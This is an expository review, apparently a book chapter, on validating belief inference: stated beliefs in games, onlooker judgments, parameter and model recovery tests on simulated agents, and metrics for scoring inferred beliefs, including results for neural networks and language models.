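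The row player wins when the choices are up and left or down and right, and the column player wins otherwise. In 40 pairs, the researchers never asked about beliefs. In another 46, each player guessed the partner's next move every round, without payment. In the last 46, each player stated a probability and earned up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic rule.

Over the first 12 rounds, row players under the scoring rule chose up at a different rate from row players who were never asked (p = 0.04). By the last 12 rounds, Rutström and Wilcox could no longer detect a difference. Unpaid guesses had no detectable effect, and column players did not change. With so many comparisons, a p-value of 0.04 would be weak evidence by itself, but they also fitted a learning model to each group of row players, and its parameters differed between the same two groups (p = 0.001). The published version, Rutström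 and Wilcox (2009), reports the effect only in early rounds and only for players with strongly unequal payoffs.

The model treats a player's belief as a running average of the partner's past moves, with older moves counting for less, and also estimates a starting belief. For row players who were never asked what they believed, the inferred starting belief that the partner would choose left was 0.89, though only 40% of partners did so in the first round. For those who stated their beliefs under the scoring rule, it was 0.45, and 35% of partners chose left. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the $3.80 prize leads row players to choose up more or less automatically, and that having to state a probability makes them think about what the partner will do. If so, the 0.89 may partly reflect how much the players wanted the prize. Its standard error is also large, at 0.29.

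Stated beliefs are an awkward check on inferences about ordinary play, because stating a belief may change how a person plays. The unpaid guesses did not seem to affect play, but they show only which move a player thinks more likely.

Other experiments have found a smaller effect. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) compared players who stated their beliefs with a separate group who did not, and concluded that asking made no significant difference. But their test results were mixed, and one test gave p = 0.0145. Neither player in their game could win an unusually large prize, which may be why the effect was small.

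### How well stated beliefs predict actions

Nyarko and Schotter provide the best-known evidence in favour of stated beliefs. In their main experiment, 28 students played a two-option game 60 times with the same partner, and stated a probability for the partner's next move before each choice. About 75% of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs, meaning they had the highest expected payoff if those beliefs were right. Nyarko and Schotter also tried two simple substitutes for the stated beliefs. One assumed that players expect the partner to repeat the last move, and the other that they expect the partner to choose each option as often as in all past rounds. Each matched about 55% of choices, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

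They also put each set of beliefs into a choice model much like the softmax rule. With stated beliefs, the model assigned a typical probability of 0.54 to the choices players made. With either substitute, it assigned 0.50, no better than chance. Stated beliefs clearly performed best, but they still left most of the behaviour unexplained.

If the stated beliefs are right, the experiment also shows how wrong an inference from actions can be. Nyarko and Schotter described the weight a player gives to the past with a single number, where 1 means that all earlier rounds count equally and 0 means that only the last one counts. When they chose the number that best matched each player's stated beliefs, the results clustered around 1. When they estimated it from the player's choices, as a researcher without stated beliefs would have to, the average was about 0, as if only the last round counted. Neither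 estimate is very reliable, because stated beliefs changed too sharply from round to round for any weighted average of past moves to match.

Rutström and Wilcox found the opposite ranking for row players under the scoring rule. The correlation between a player's belief that the partner would go left and the player's choice of up averaged 0.29 for inferred beliefs and 0.21 for stated ones. The advantage is small, and three statistical tests of it gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.10. The comparison is also biased towards inferred beliefs, because Rutström and Wilcox fitted the belief part of their model to the same choices they then tested it on, whereas the players stated their beliefs before choosing. For column players, whose payoffs were balanced, the results resembled Nyarko and Schotter's. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, and stated beliefs may predict choices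 well mainly when nothing else is influencing the player.

Even a perfect match between statements and choices would not prove that the statements were accurate. A player might choose a move on a hunch and then state a belief that makes the move look sensible. Nyarko and Schotter raise this possibility and can rule out only one version of it, in which players secretly follow the average of past moves.

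Their players were also poor forecasters, and would have earned slightly more by reporting that average ($4.43 instead of $4.26). This is not evidence that they misreported their beliefs, because a scoring rule pays for being right about the partner, and a player who honestly reports a false belief earns less.

### When people act against their stated beliefs

In more complicated games, people often act against their stated beliefs. In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-person games, each with three options per player, and say what they expected their opponents to do. On average, participants failed to make the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Using a statistical test that allowed for random mistakes, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the choices and the statements came from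 the same beliefs. They suggest that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing. If the researchers are right, asking people what they believed led them to form a more thoughtful belief than the one they had acted on.

Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more agreement in ten other three-option games, where 67% of choices were best responses to stated beliefs. These rates are hard to compare directly because a random choice is more likely to be a best response when there are fewer options. One rough correction is to assume that some choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random.

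| Experiment | Options | Best responses to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice | Choices that follow the belief, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's players no longer look unusually consistent.

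Wolff and Folli explain the mismatches by supposing that people are often unsure what they believe. In their model, a person has a spread of probabilities in mind and draws one at random to make the choice, then draws again to answer the question. Say the neighbour would take an umbrella if the chance of rain were above 0.3, and four fifths of the probabilities that come to mind are above that. The choice and the answer fall on the same side of 0.3 with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So nearly a third of the neighbour's answers would contradict the choice, even though the neighbour always answers sincerely and acts on the probability drawn at the time.

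To test this, 55 participants each made 24 choices among four labelled boxes, winning €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected person had picked in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, they saw a sample of between 0 and 360 earlier picks. Wolff and Folli had expected larger samples to make people more consistent, but on average sample size made no difference. They say they devised the model to explain this result. Under the model, new information should make people surer when it agrees with what they already thought and less sure when it doesn't. The data fit this prediction, since larger samples went with more consistency when the box a participant called least likely was also the least popular in the sample, and with less consistency when it was not.

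Careless reporting might produce the same pattern, though. If larger samples make people choose the least popular box more reliably, a careless report that names a different box will contradict the choice more often. A further experiment provides better evidence. Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same probabilities again after a seven-second pause. Participants often gave different answers, although they had learned nothing new.

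A mismatch between what people say they believe and what a method infers from their actions can have several explanations. Suppose a woman says that the chance of rain is 0.1 and leaves with an umbrella. An observer who assumes she would lose 10 by getting wet and 3 by carrying the umbrella will infer that she thinks rain is more likely than she said.

- **The report may be wrong.** She might really believe 0.6 and have said 0.1 to sound cheerful, or without thinking.
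- **The inference may be wrong.** If she would actually lose 40 by getting wet, a belief of 0.1 makes her carry the umbrella with probability 0.73.
- **The belief may not have driven the choice.** Perhaps she takes the umbrella every day out of habit.

If she is as unsure as Wolff and Folli suggest, her report and her choice may both be sincere but come from different beliefs. To decide among these explanations, an observer would need more evidence than her answer and her choice about the umbrella, such as what she does after the forecast changes or, in a laboratory, recordings of her brain activity.

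### Asking onlookers

Rats and shapes on a screen can't state probabilities, but people readily say what such agents seem to believe. The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues is a larger version of the food-truck experiment. Sixteen people again rated the student's desires and starting beliefs, after watching animations that varied the buildings, the trucks, the starting point and the route. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 of the 78 scenes, leaving out five in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent.

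In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw a person searching for food among three carts whose positions were hidden from the viewers. The viewers knew which food the person preferred and that the two preferred carts might be closed. They used only this knowledge and the person's path to rate how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the answers of their program and of three simpler alternatives. The table gives each one's correlation with the average ratings.

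| Program | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full program did best overall, which is good evidence that people interpret movement by assuming that others see, learn and plan sensibly. The results for beliefs are less convincing, because the last program in the table predicted ratings of beliefs almost exactly as well. That program has no representation of a mind and simply converts movement towards or away from a truck into ratings, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences, but the correlation did not show this.

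A higher correlation would still show only that the program judges beliefs as people do. The researchers chose β, the consistency parameter in the softmax rule, to fit the onlookers' ratings, so β measures how consistent people think others are, which may differ from how consistent others actually are.

Onlookers and a program can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose ten onlookers see the neighbour leave with an umbrella, and all assume that the neighbour would lose 10 by getting wet. They conclude that the neighbour probably thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, and a program built on the same assumption gives the same answer. But the neighbour thinks the chance is 0.2 and would lose 20 by getting wet. Asking a thousand onlookers would make their average more precise without bringing it closer to 0.2. A program given the neighbour's real loss would get the belief right, but would score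 badly if it were judged by its agreement with the onlookers.

Baker and colleagues accept that onlookers' judgments can differ from what the agent believes. They think people may plan efficiently when walking to get food, so onlookers who assume this would often be right. In other areas, they write, people may expect others to be more rational than they are. A program that reproduced onlookers' judgments in those areas would also reproduce their mistakes.

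Palfrey and Wang's experiment suggests how much an outsider's view can differ from a player's own. Their students watched the first five rounds of play by seven pairs from Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, then forecast each move in the next five. The original players had stated beliefs about the same moves, under a similar payment rule. The correlation between the onlookers' average forecasts and the players' stated beliefs was 0.17 under the quadratic payment rule and close to zero under the other two payment rules. The onlookers were forecasting moves, not beliefs, so people asked directly about the players' beliefs might do better. But knowing the game and the record of play wasn't enough to arrive at the players' stated beliefs.

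Onlookers' ratings are the right standard for a program that is meant to interpret people as other people do, such as one that warns a driver how pedestrians will interpret a sudden stop. Stated beliefs are useful for predicting choices when the stakes are balanced and asking doesn't change the behaviour, and they are the obvious evidence about what people think they believe. Neither ratings nor stated beliefs can establish whether an inferred belief is correct. If a method infers 0.6, the person says 0.4 and onlookers say 0.7, any of the three could be right, or all could be wrong.

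## Testing a method on simulated agents with known beliefs

For a simulated agent, there is a right answer. A researcher has written the belief into a program, so if a method infers 0.6 and the number in the program is 0.4, the method is wrong. This makes recovery tests possible. Researchers simulate agents with beliefs they have chosen, infer those beliefs from the actions alone, and compare the two. For the neighbour with the umbrella, a recovery test goes like this:

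1. Choose a world and a choice model. The neighbour decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, using the softmax rule with a = 1, L = 10 and c = 3.
2. Set the belief. The neighbour puts the chance of rain at 0.4 every day.
3. Generate actions. The rule makes the probability of carrying 0.73, so the program draws a random number for each of 100 days and records an umbrella on about 73 of them.
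4. Hide the belief. The method receives the 100 choices and the values of a, L and c, but not the 0.4.
5. Run the method. With 73 umbrella days, the log odds of carrying are ln(73/27) = 0.99. The choice model sets this equal to 10b − 3, so b = 0.40.
6. Compare the estimate with the true belief.
7. Repeat with new random numbers, other beliefs and other numbers of days.

The last step is needed because one good estimate could be luck. Another run might produce 69 umbrella days and an estimate of 0.38, or 78 days and an estimate of 0.43. The standard error, which is the typical size of these chance errors, is roughly

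1 / (aL√(n × p(1 − p))) = 1 / (10√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27)) = 0.02

where n is the number of days and p is the probability of carrying. Four times as many days would halve it. It also depends on the belief itself:

| True belief | Umbrella days expected in 100 | Standard error with 100 days | Standard error with 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
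| 0.6 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 99 | 0.12 | 0.039 |

The method estimates a belief of 0.4 well and a belief of 0.8 badly, although the choice model is exactly right in both cases. A neighbour who believes 0.8 almost always takes the umbrella, and in about half of all 100-day runs never leaves it at home. The formula then gives an infinite estimate, which the method has to cap at 1. If the neighbour leaves the umbrella at home on just one day, the estimate drops to 0.76. A heavier umbrella would solve the problem. If carrying it reduced utility by 7, this neighbour would take it on 73% of days, and the standard error would fall back to 0.02.

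So far, L has been an input to the method. If the method has to estimate L as well, it cannot recover b, however many days the test covers, because the data determine only the product bL. The software will still return an estimate of b, but the estimate will depend on where its search started or on what the programmer assumed.

A researcher who reruns the search from different starting points will notice that high estimates of b come with low estimates of L. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends checking whether quantities that were independent in the simulation are correlated in the estimates. Without this check, a researcher who found the same pattern in real people might wrongly conclude that those who hate getting wet tend to think rain is unlikely. The test also has to vary L. If every simulated neighbour had a loss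 of 10 and the search always began at 10, the estimates of b could look accurate only because the search started at the true value of L.

Researchers can also use a recovery test to try a remedy before recruiting anyone. Suppose they simulate 100 ordinary days and another 100 on which the neighbour pays a fine of 10 for being caught in the rain without an umbrella, and the umbrella costs 7 to carry. The method can now recover both b and L, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 1.3. This assumes that the neighbour weighs the fine at face value, which a real neighbour might not do.

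A recovery test can provide evidence that the code is correct, that the data are sufficient to recover the belief, and that the analysis can distinguish rival models. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others.

### Finding mistakes in the code

When recovered values match the true ones poorly, Wilson and Collins say the cause is either a bug or too little data, and that in their experience a bug is fairly likely. Simulating more data usually shows which it is. Suppose a programmer uses base-10 logarithms in step 5 where the formula needs natural ones. For a true belief of 0.4, the estimate will settle at 0.34 however many days the researcher simulates. With a real neighbour's data, 0.34 would look reasonable, so the bug would go unnoticed.

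Testing only one belief could miss this bug. At a true belief of 0.3, the log odds are zero in any base, so the estimate is correct, but at a true belief of 0.6, the estimate is 0.43. The correlation between true and estimated beliefs would still be nearly perfect, because the estimates rise in step with the true values. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to plot the recovered values against the true ones as well as calculating the correlation.

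A recovery test can't detect a mistake that affects the simulation and the inference equally. If both programs use the same faulty function for the choice model, the errors cancel out and the estimates still match the simulated agents' known beliefs.

Some simulations support a weaker claim, that a theory is precise and consistent enough to run as a program. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose an account of how people infer others' beliefs from what those others have seen and heard, in what order, and from whom. In their main example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but a friend Sam trusts has told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. Their program infers that Sam believes the bag contains popcorn. If they remove both her trust in the friend and the instruction, the program infers that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

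Gurney and Marsella call this program a "consistency witness". It shows that their five definitions are consistent with each other under formulas and parameter values they chose for illustration. They say it does not test whether the results hold for other values or fit real people. It also isn't a recovery test, because it works through a few fixed scenarios rather than recovering beliefs from many different simulated agents.

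### Finding out how much data is enough

In the umbrella example, the belief never changes. When an agent learns, researchers usually try to recover its learning rule and use it to reconstruct the agent's belief at each moment. Wilson and Collins simulate players choosing between two slot machines, which pay out 20% and 80% of the time. A player starts with an estimate of 0 for each machine. After each play, the player moves the estimate for that machine a fixed fraction of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This fraction is called the learning rate. The player then chooses the next machine by the softmax rule.

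A method that gets a player's learning rate wrong will also infer the wrong beliefs. After three wins in a row, a player with a learning rate of 0.1 believes that the machine pays out 27% of the time. A method that estimated the learning rate at 0.3 would infer a belief of 66%.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players making 1,000 choices each. Parameter recovery was fairly good when the softmax consistency parameter was between 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. At lower values, players choose almost at random, so their beliefs barely affect what they do. At much higher values, they always pick the machine they think is better, so their choices show which estimate is higher but not by how much. A method can therefore work for one range of agents and fail for another. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating agents whose parameters cover the range found in the real data.

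Inferring some beliefs requires a different kind of data, not just more of it. Hess, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry*, studied a task in which people chose 160 times between two patterns, only one of which paid out each time. The odds changed during the task, sometimes quickly. In their models, a learner has beliefs about which pattern will pay out and about how quickly the odds are changing. One parameter controls how readily the learner revises the second belief.

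Hess and colleagues simulated 100 learners under each of seven models and tried to recover a parameter for the learner's belief about how quickly the odds are changing. In three of the models, response times didn't depend on the learner's beliefs, and the correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.30 to 0.54. In the other four, they did, and the correlation rose to between 0.67 and 0.81. This belief has only a faint effect on which pattern someone picks, but it may also affect how long they take. The improvement depends on that second effect being real. Hess and colleagues found some support for it in data from 59 people, which the models with the link fitted better than those without it.

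Recovering a parameter accurately from simulated choices doesn't show that it means what its name suggests. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five common tasks, fitted a model to each task, and ran recovery tests with the fitted values. For most parameters, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.75. But parameters that should have measured the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated, including learning rates. The evidence on learning rates is weak, since only two tasks had one and one of those tasks gave unreliable results. Still, recovering a "learning rate" from simulated choices shows only that the number can be estimated from those choices. Testing whether a person has one learning rate that applies across tasks requires data from people.

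### Telling rival models apart

Researchers often want to know how an agent forms its beliefs. Suppose one neighbour checks the sky each morning and puts the chance of rain at 0.2 when the sky is clear and 0.4 when it is dark. Another never looks up and always puts the chance at 0.3. With the usual losses, the first neighbour carries an umbrella with probability 0.27 on clear days and 0.73 on dark days, while the second carries one with probability 0.5 every day.

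To find out whether ten days of observations are enough to distinguish them, a researcher simulates each neighbour many times and checks which of the two models makes each record more probable. This is called model recovery. Researchers present the results in a confusion matrix, where each row is a kind of simulated agent and each column is a model that might fit best.

| Simulated neighbour | "Checks the sky" fits better | "Never looks" fits better |
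|---|---|---|
| Checks the sky | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Never looks | 0.17 | 0.83 |

If the analysis never made a mistake, the diagonal from top left to bottom right would contain only ones. Here, it wrongly classifies more than a quarter of the neighbours who check the sky as not checking it. With 40 days, the numbers on the diagonal rise to 0.95 and 0.92.

A researcher with real data needs to use the matrix in reverse, to infer from the best-fitting model which kind of agent probably produced the data. If the two kinds of neighbour are equally common and the "checks the sky" model fits a ten-day record better, the probability that the neighbour checks the sky is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.17) = 0.81. Wilson and Collins call a table of these probabilities an inversion matrix.

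The umbrella models have no adjustable numbers, but most models do, and a model with more of them can fit almost anything. Researchers therefore add a penalty. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + k ln(T)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of choices. The model with the lowest score wins. Model recovery shows whether the penalty suits the problem. Wilson and Collins applied it to five models of the slot-machine players, ranging from random button-pressing to a combination of learning and habit with four parameters. When the simulated players could be very inconsistent, the analysis always identified the random ones correctly but recognised the most complex ones only 30% of the time. The inversion matrix looked quite different. If the random model fitted best, there was only a 54% chance that it had produced the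 data, because many inconsistent learners ended up in that column too. If the most complex model fitted best, the chance was 97%. With more consistent players, the models were much easier to tell apart.

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* describes the same kind of check on 12 models of how people revise their beliefs. The analysis recovered nearly all of them, including an optimistically biased learner and a rational Bayesian one. If it had confused those two, a finding that people are optimistic might have been an artifact of the analysis.

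Model comparison covers only the models a researcher thought to include. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in which a simulated agent learns which option is better rewarded, and then the better and worse options swap. The researchers fit two wrong models to its choices. One repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, and the other tends to repeat recent choices regardless of reward. The second model fits better because the agent's choices come in long runs. But because it ignores rewards, it never switches to the option that has become better when the researchers simulate it. A researcher who relied on the fit would wrongly conclude that the agent had no beliefs about rewards. Simulating the better-fitting model and comparing its behaviour with the original data would reveal the mistake.

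### Agents that miss a change

The agents so far follow rules a few lines long. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, gave an early demonstration with agents that had learned their behaviour. These agents were neural networks that moved around mazes on an 11×11 grid. Each had to reach a star and then its favourite of four coloured objects. The agents could see only part of the maze. A 3×3 agent saw the squares next to it, a 9×9 agent saw four squares in every direction, and others saw an area in between or were blind. Most could remember what they had seen.

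When an agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. If this happened out of its view, the agent still set off towards the place where it had last seen its favourite object, as someone with a false belief would.

A second network, the observer, received the whole maze as input, including swaps the agent had missed, but not how far the agent could see. It had to infer that from four earlier episodes of the agent's behaviour. Unlike the methods described earlier, it had no built-in choice model and learned from examples how agents behave. Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested it on agents it had not been trained on.

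For agents with a 5×5 view, the observer correctly predicted that a swap within two squares would stop the agent from turning back, and that a more distant one would not. In ordinary mazes it was less accurate, predicting that distant swaps would affect agents somewhat more than they did. Surprisingly, it did about as well when its training had included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that an observer can learn to treat agents as acting on their own picture of the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it. But the observer may have learned only that distant objects seldom affect an agent's next move, and nothing about agents' beliefs.

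The researchers therefore trained each agent to report its beliefs at every step, giving the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or missing. The observer learned to predict these reports from behaviour, using the training agents' reports as labels, and then predicted them for new agents. It correctly predicted that swaps would change an agent's report when visible but not when hidden, and that agents with wider views would notice swaps farther away.

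This record is weaker than the one in the umbrella test, where the program uses the neighbour's 0.4 to calculate how often the neighbour carries an umbrella. In these networks, the report and the next move are both computed from the same memory, but the report does not cause the move, so a network could in principle report one location and act on another. Training the observer also required thousands of examples labelled with beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that nobody has such direct access to other people's beliefs.

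The observer easily recognised blind agents and 3×3 agents but hardly distinguished 7×7 agents from 9×9 ones. A 7×7 agent sees three squares in each direction and a 9×9 agent sees four, so a 7×7 agent walking towards an object spots it only one step later. Both remember what they have seen, and they probably take much the same routes. The clearest evidence of which was which would be its response to a swap that moved its favourite object to or from a position exactly four squares away. But even if an agent reached the star in all four earlier episodes, the chance that the observer had seen no swap of any kind was 0.9⁴, or about two thirds. Agents with wide views were also often slow to react to swaps they could see, which would have made the two kinds even harder to tell apart.

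Yet the two kinds of agent can have different beliefs. After a swap four squares away, a 9×9 agent can know where its favourite object is while a 7×7 agent is mistaken. An observer that can't tell which agent it is watching must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one.

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that the observer may have failed because the earlier behaviour contained too little information, or because the observer gained too little from making the distinction. The second reason is plausible because they penalised the observer in this experiment for storing details about each agent, so it may have discarded a difference that rarely improved its predictions. Showing it more episodes, with swaps placed four squares away, would help decide between these explanations.

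The blind agents are a clearer case. Each earned a reward for reaching one particular object, but none could see where it was, so their behaviour did not depend on which object it was. The observer could only rely on what was typical of agents in general, and a better method would not have helped. Rabinowitz and colleagues knew what the observer had missed only because they had built the agents.

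## How to score inferred beliefs when the true ones are known

Most simulated agents have many beliefs, so researchers running a recovery test have to summarize many errors in one or two numbers. Different summaries can rank the same methods in opposite orders, and some give high scores to methods that have learned nothing about the agent.

### How far apart two beliefs are

The most direct measure is the average distance between the inferred belief and the true one. Wu and colleagues simulated their forager for 5,000 time steps and instead reported the correlation between its beliefs about the food boxes and the inferred ones. As with the logarithm bug, the correlation can be high even when the inferred values are wrong.

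When a belief is about where an object is, the error in the inferred belief can be measured in metres. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that follows a person through a house after someone has moved most of the objects. The robot estimates where the person thinks each object is from what the person could have seen. The researchers treat objects of the same kind, such as spoons, as interchangeable. For each kind, they pair the inferred locations with the believed ones so that the total distance is as short as possible, then divide by the number of objects. With ten objects, an average of one metre can mean that every object is a metre out, or that nine are exactly right and the tenth is ten metres away in another room.

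Kolb and colleagues also measure how far the person's beliefs are from the real locations. If that distance is small, the test is too easy, because a robot could score well by assuming the person knows everything it knows. When they ran the simulation with nothing moved, the error still reached almost 0.25 metres. They attribute this to the simulator, so differences smaller than that mean little.

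Averages can also hide the shape of a belief. Someone who thinks her keys are equally likely to be at home or at the office, ten kilometres away, has an average believed location five kilometres down the road. So does someone who is certain they are in a café halfway. The distance between the averages is zero, but the two will look in different places. A common measure that avoids this problem is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

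D = Σ b(s) ln(b(s) / b̂(s))

where b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s and b̂(s) is the probability the method infers. It is zero only when the two agree about every state. It also treats errors of the same size differently. Inferring 0.6 when the neighbour believes 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.08, while inferring 0.01 when the neighbour believes 0.21 gives 0.46. The second method has almost ruled out something that the neighbour takes seriously.

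### When most beliefs are true

Many tests use beliefs that are either right or wrong, such as whether a shop is open. These tests can be scored by accuracy, the proportion of items the method gets right, but accuracy is a poor guide when false beliefs are rare. Doering and colleagues provide a clear example.

The 24 destinations come in six kinds, such as places to eat or study, with four of each. A simulated pedestrian picks an activity and then a place for it, skipping any place they believe is closed. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs as labels. For each new walk, the network is given the start of that walk and some of the same pedestrian's other walks. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and which places they believe are closed, then uses these estimates and the path so far to predict the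 destination.

The program got 76.1% of the beliefs right, which is worse than always guessing that the pedestrian believed every place was open. No pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so that guess would be right at least 79% of the time. It would average 86.5% across the eight patterns of belief in the simulation, because only 13.5% of the entries were "closed".

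Doering and colleagues therefore put more weight on the F1 score, which counts only false beliefs as successes. Precision is the proportion of places marked closed that the pedestrian really believes are closed. Recall is the proportion of the pedestrian's false beliefs that the method finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. Suppose a pedestrian believes that four of the 24 places are closed.

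| What the method marks as closed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Everything | 17% | 17% | 100% | 29% |
| Three of the four, and five others | 75% | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Three of the four, and no others | 96% | 100% | 75% | 86% |

The method in the third row has lower accuracy than one that marks nothing, but is far more useful for correcting the pedestrian's mistakes.

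The program's F1 was 33.3% on the walks used to monitor training. If this score and the 76.1% accuracy describe the same entries, the program found about 1.4 of the 3.25 false beliefs in an average walk and wrongly reported about 3.9 others. Doering and colleagues point out that the all-open guess has an F1 of zero, and conclude that the program does better than trivial guessing.

Other trivial guesses score much higher than zero, though. Marking every place closed on every walk would give an F1 of 24%. Some places appear in more of the eight patterns than others. One can calculate from the published list of patterns that marking the same four frequently closed places on every walk would give an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 34%, both slightly higher than the program's scores. On separate test walks, the program's F1 was 39%, but marking a fixed list of nine places would give 41%.

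The program may still have learned something about individual pedestrians. Doering and colleagues compared walks on which a pedestrian believed a particular place was closed with walks on which the same pedestrian believed it was open. In most groups of cases, the program gave "closed" a higher probability when the pedestrian believed it, which a fixed list couldn't do. This is better evidence than the F1 score, though the difference in probability was close to zero in one group and did not grow steadily with the number of past visits.

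They also tried a version with more false beliefs, in which 29.8% of the entries were closed. F1 rose to 52%, which they take as a sign that the rarity of false beliefs had lowered the program's score. But the F1 from marking every entry closed also rose, from 24% to 46%, so the program's lead over that guess shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6.

### Getting the whole belief state right

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. Language models read stories about five people who share their calendars and then learn of changes. Each person has beliefs about five calendars with 16 slots each, and the belief state a model infers for that person counts as correct only if all 80 entries are correct. The models infer these beliefs from what each person has been told rather than from what the person does, but the scoring problem is the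 same.

In one story, B learns that an appointment in slot 8 can no longer move, and tells only D. The other three people still believe that it can. The language model Qwen3.5-27B attributed the new belief to all five. It got 397 of the 400 entries right, or 99%, but it got the whole belief state right only for B and D. The three errors were the only entries where someone's belief differed from the facts.

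A program that gave the real calendars as its answer for every person's beliefs would score almost as well by entry. Yin and colleagues calculate that, on 81 such stories with private messages, it would get 98.5% of entries right, 20% of whole belief states, and none of the entries where someone's belief was out of date. The 20% comes from the one person in each story who receives every message.

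Scoring whole states has a drawback too, because a state with one wrong entry scores the same as a state with all 80 wrong. A method that got each entry right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would get the whole state right only 45% of the time. Scoring the out-of-date beliefs separately is often more informative. In another part of the study, models read about two people moving objects around a house and said where each person thought the objects were. Qwen3.5-9B got 60% of all entries right and Qwen3.5-27B got 63%, but on out-of-date beliefs they got 7% and 40%.

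### Predicting actions without recovering beliefs

Outside simulations, researchers can usually score only predicted actions, so they need to know how much a good prediction reveals about the inferred beliefs. Doering and colleagues tested this by training a version of their program with no belief component. Its accuracy at predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full program's, and slightly higher at some stages of the walk. With so few places closed, a pedestrian's false beliefs seldom affect where they go. The full program could therefore have inferred those beliefs very well or very badly with little effect on its predictions.

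Choosing a program by how well it predicts behaviour can make its inferred beliefs worse. During training, F1 on false beliefs peaked at 40.4%, but it had fallen to 33.3% in the version that Doering and colleagues kept because it predicted destinations best.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, found a similar gap with simulated doctors who test a patient until they are ready to give a diagnosis. Four methods were about equally good at predicting when the doctors would stop testing, with errors between 5.4 and 6.4 and uncertainties of roughly 1. The researchers then summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the doctor's true and inferred beliefs over all steps. Their own method scored 0.0006 and the other three scored between 0.026 and 0.043, at least 40 times as much.

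In a second simulation, the doctor wrongly believes that the test seldom misses the disease, and declares the patient healthy after two negative results. Hüyük and colleagues' method correctly infers that the doctor is about 90% confident in this diagnosis. Another method predicts much the same behaviour but puts the confidence at about 70%, because it assumes that the doctor knows how reliable the test is.

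Two different accounts can explain why a doctor stops testing after two negative results. Suppose the doctor starts out 50% sure that the patient is healthy, and thinks a negative result is three times as likely from a healthy patient as from a sick one. Two negative results raise the odds of health to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If the result is really only one and a half times as likely, the odds should be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A doctor who stops because they believe they are 90% sure is cautious but misjudges the test, while one who understands the test and stops at 69% is hasty. A hospital would want to respond differently to each.

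Actions sometimes don't show which value of an inferred variable means that a person holds a belief. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) train a program on people's decisions in disasters without any labels for their beliefs. The program might have an internal variable that is 1 for people who think their home is in danger and 0 for the rest. If the two values swapped meanings throughout the program, it would predict the same actions, but a belief score of 90% would become 10%. Chen and colleagues prevent the swap by tying each variable to a language model's representation of the belief in words. They also argue for scoring beliefs separately from actions.

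A model can predict an action correctly while getting some of the underlying beliefs wrong, because an action often depends on only one belief. In the household task, Yin and colleagues asked models where a person would look for a given object. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose correctly in 145 of 218 cases, but its separate account of what the two people believed contained at least one error in all 145.

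Correct beliefs don't guarantee correct predictions either. In the calendar task, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, recovered all 455 belief states in a matched set of stories. When asked to plan five meetings from each person's point of view, it found the best plan in 309 of the 455 cases, because planning also takes calculation.

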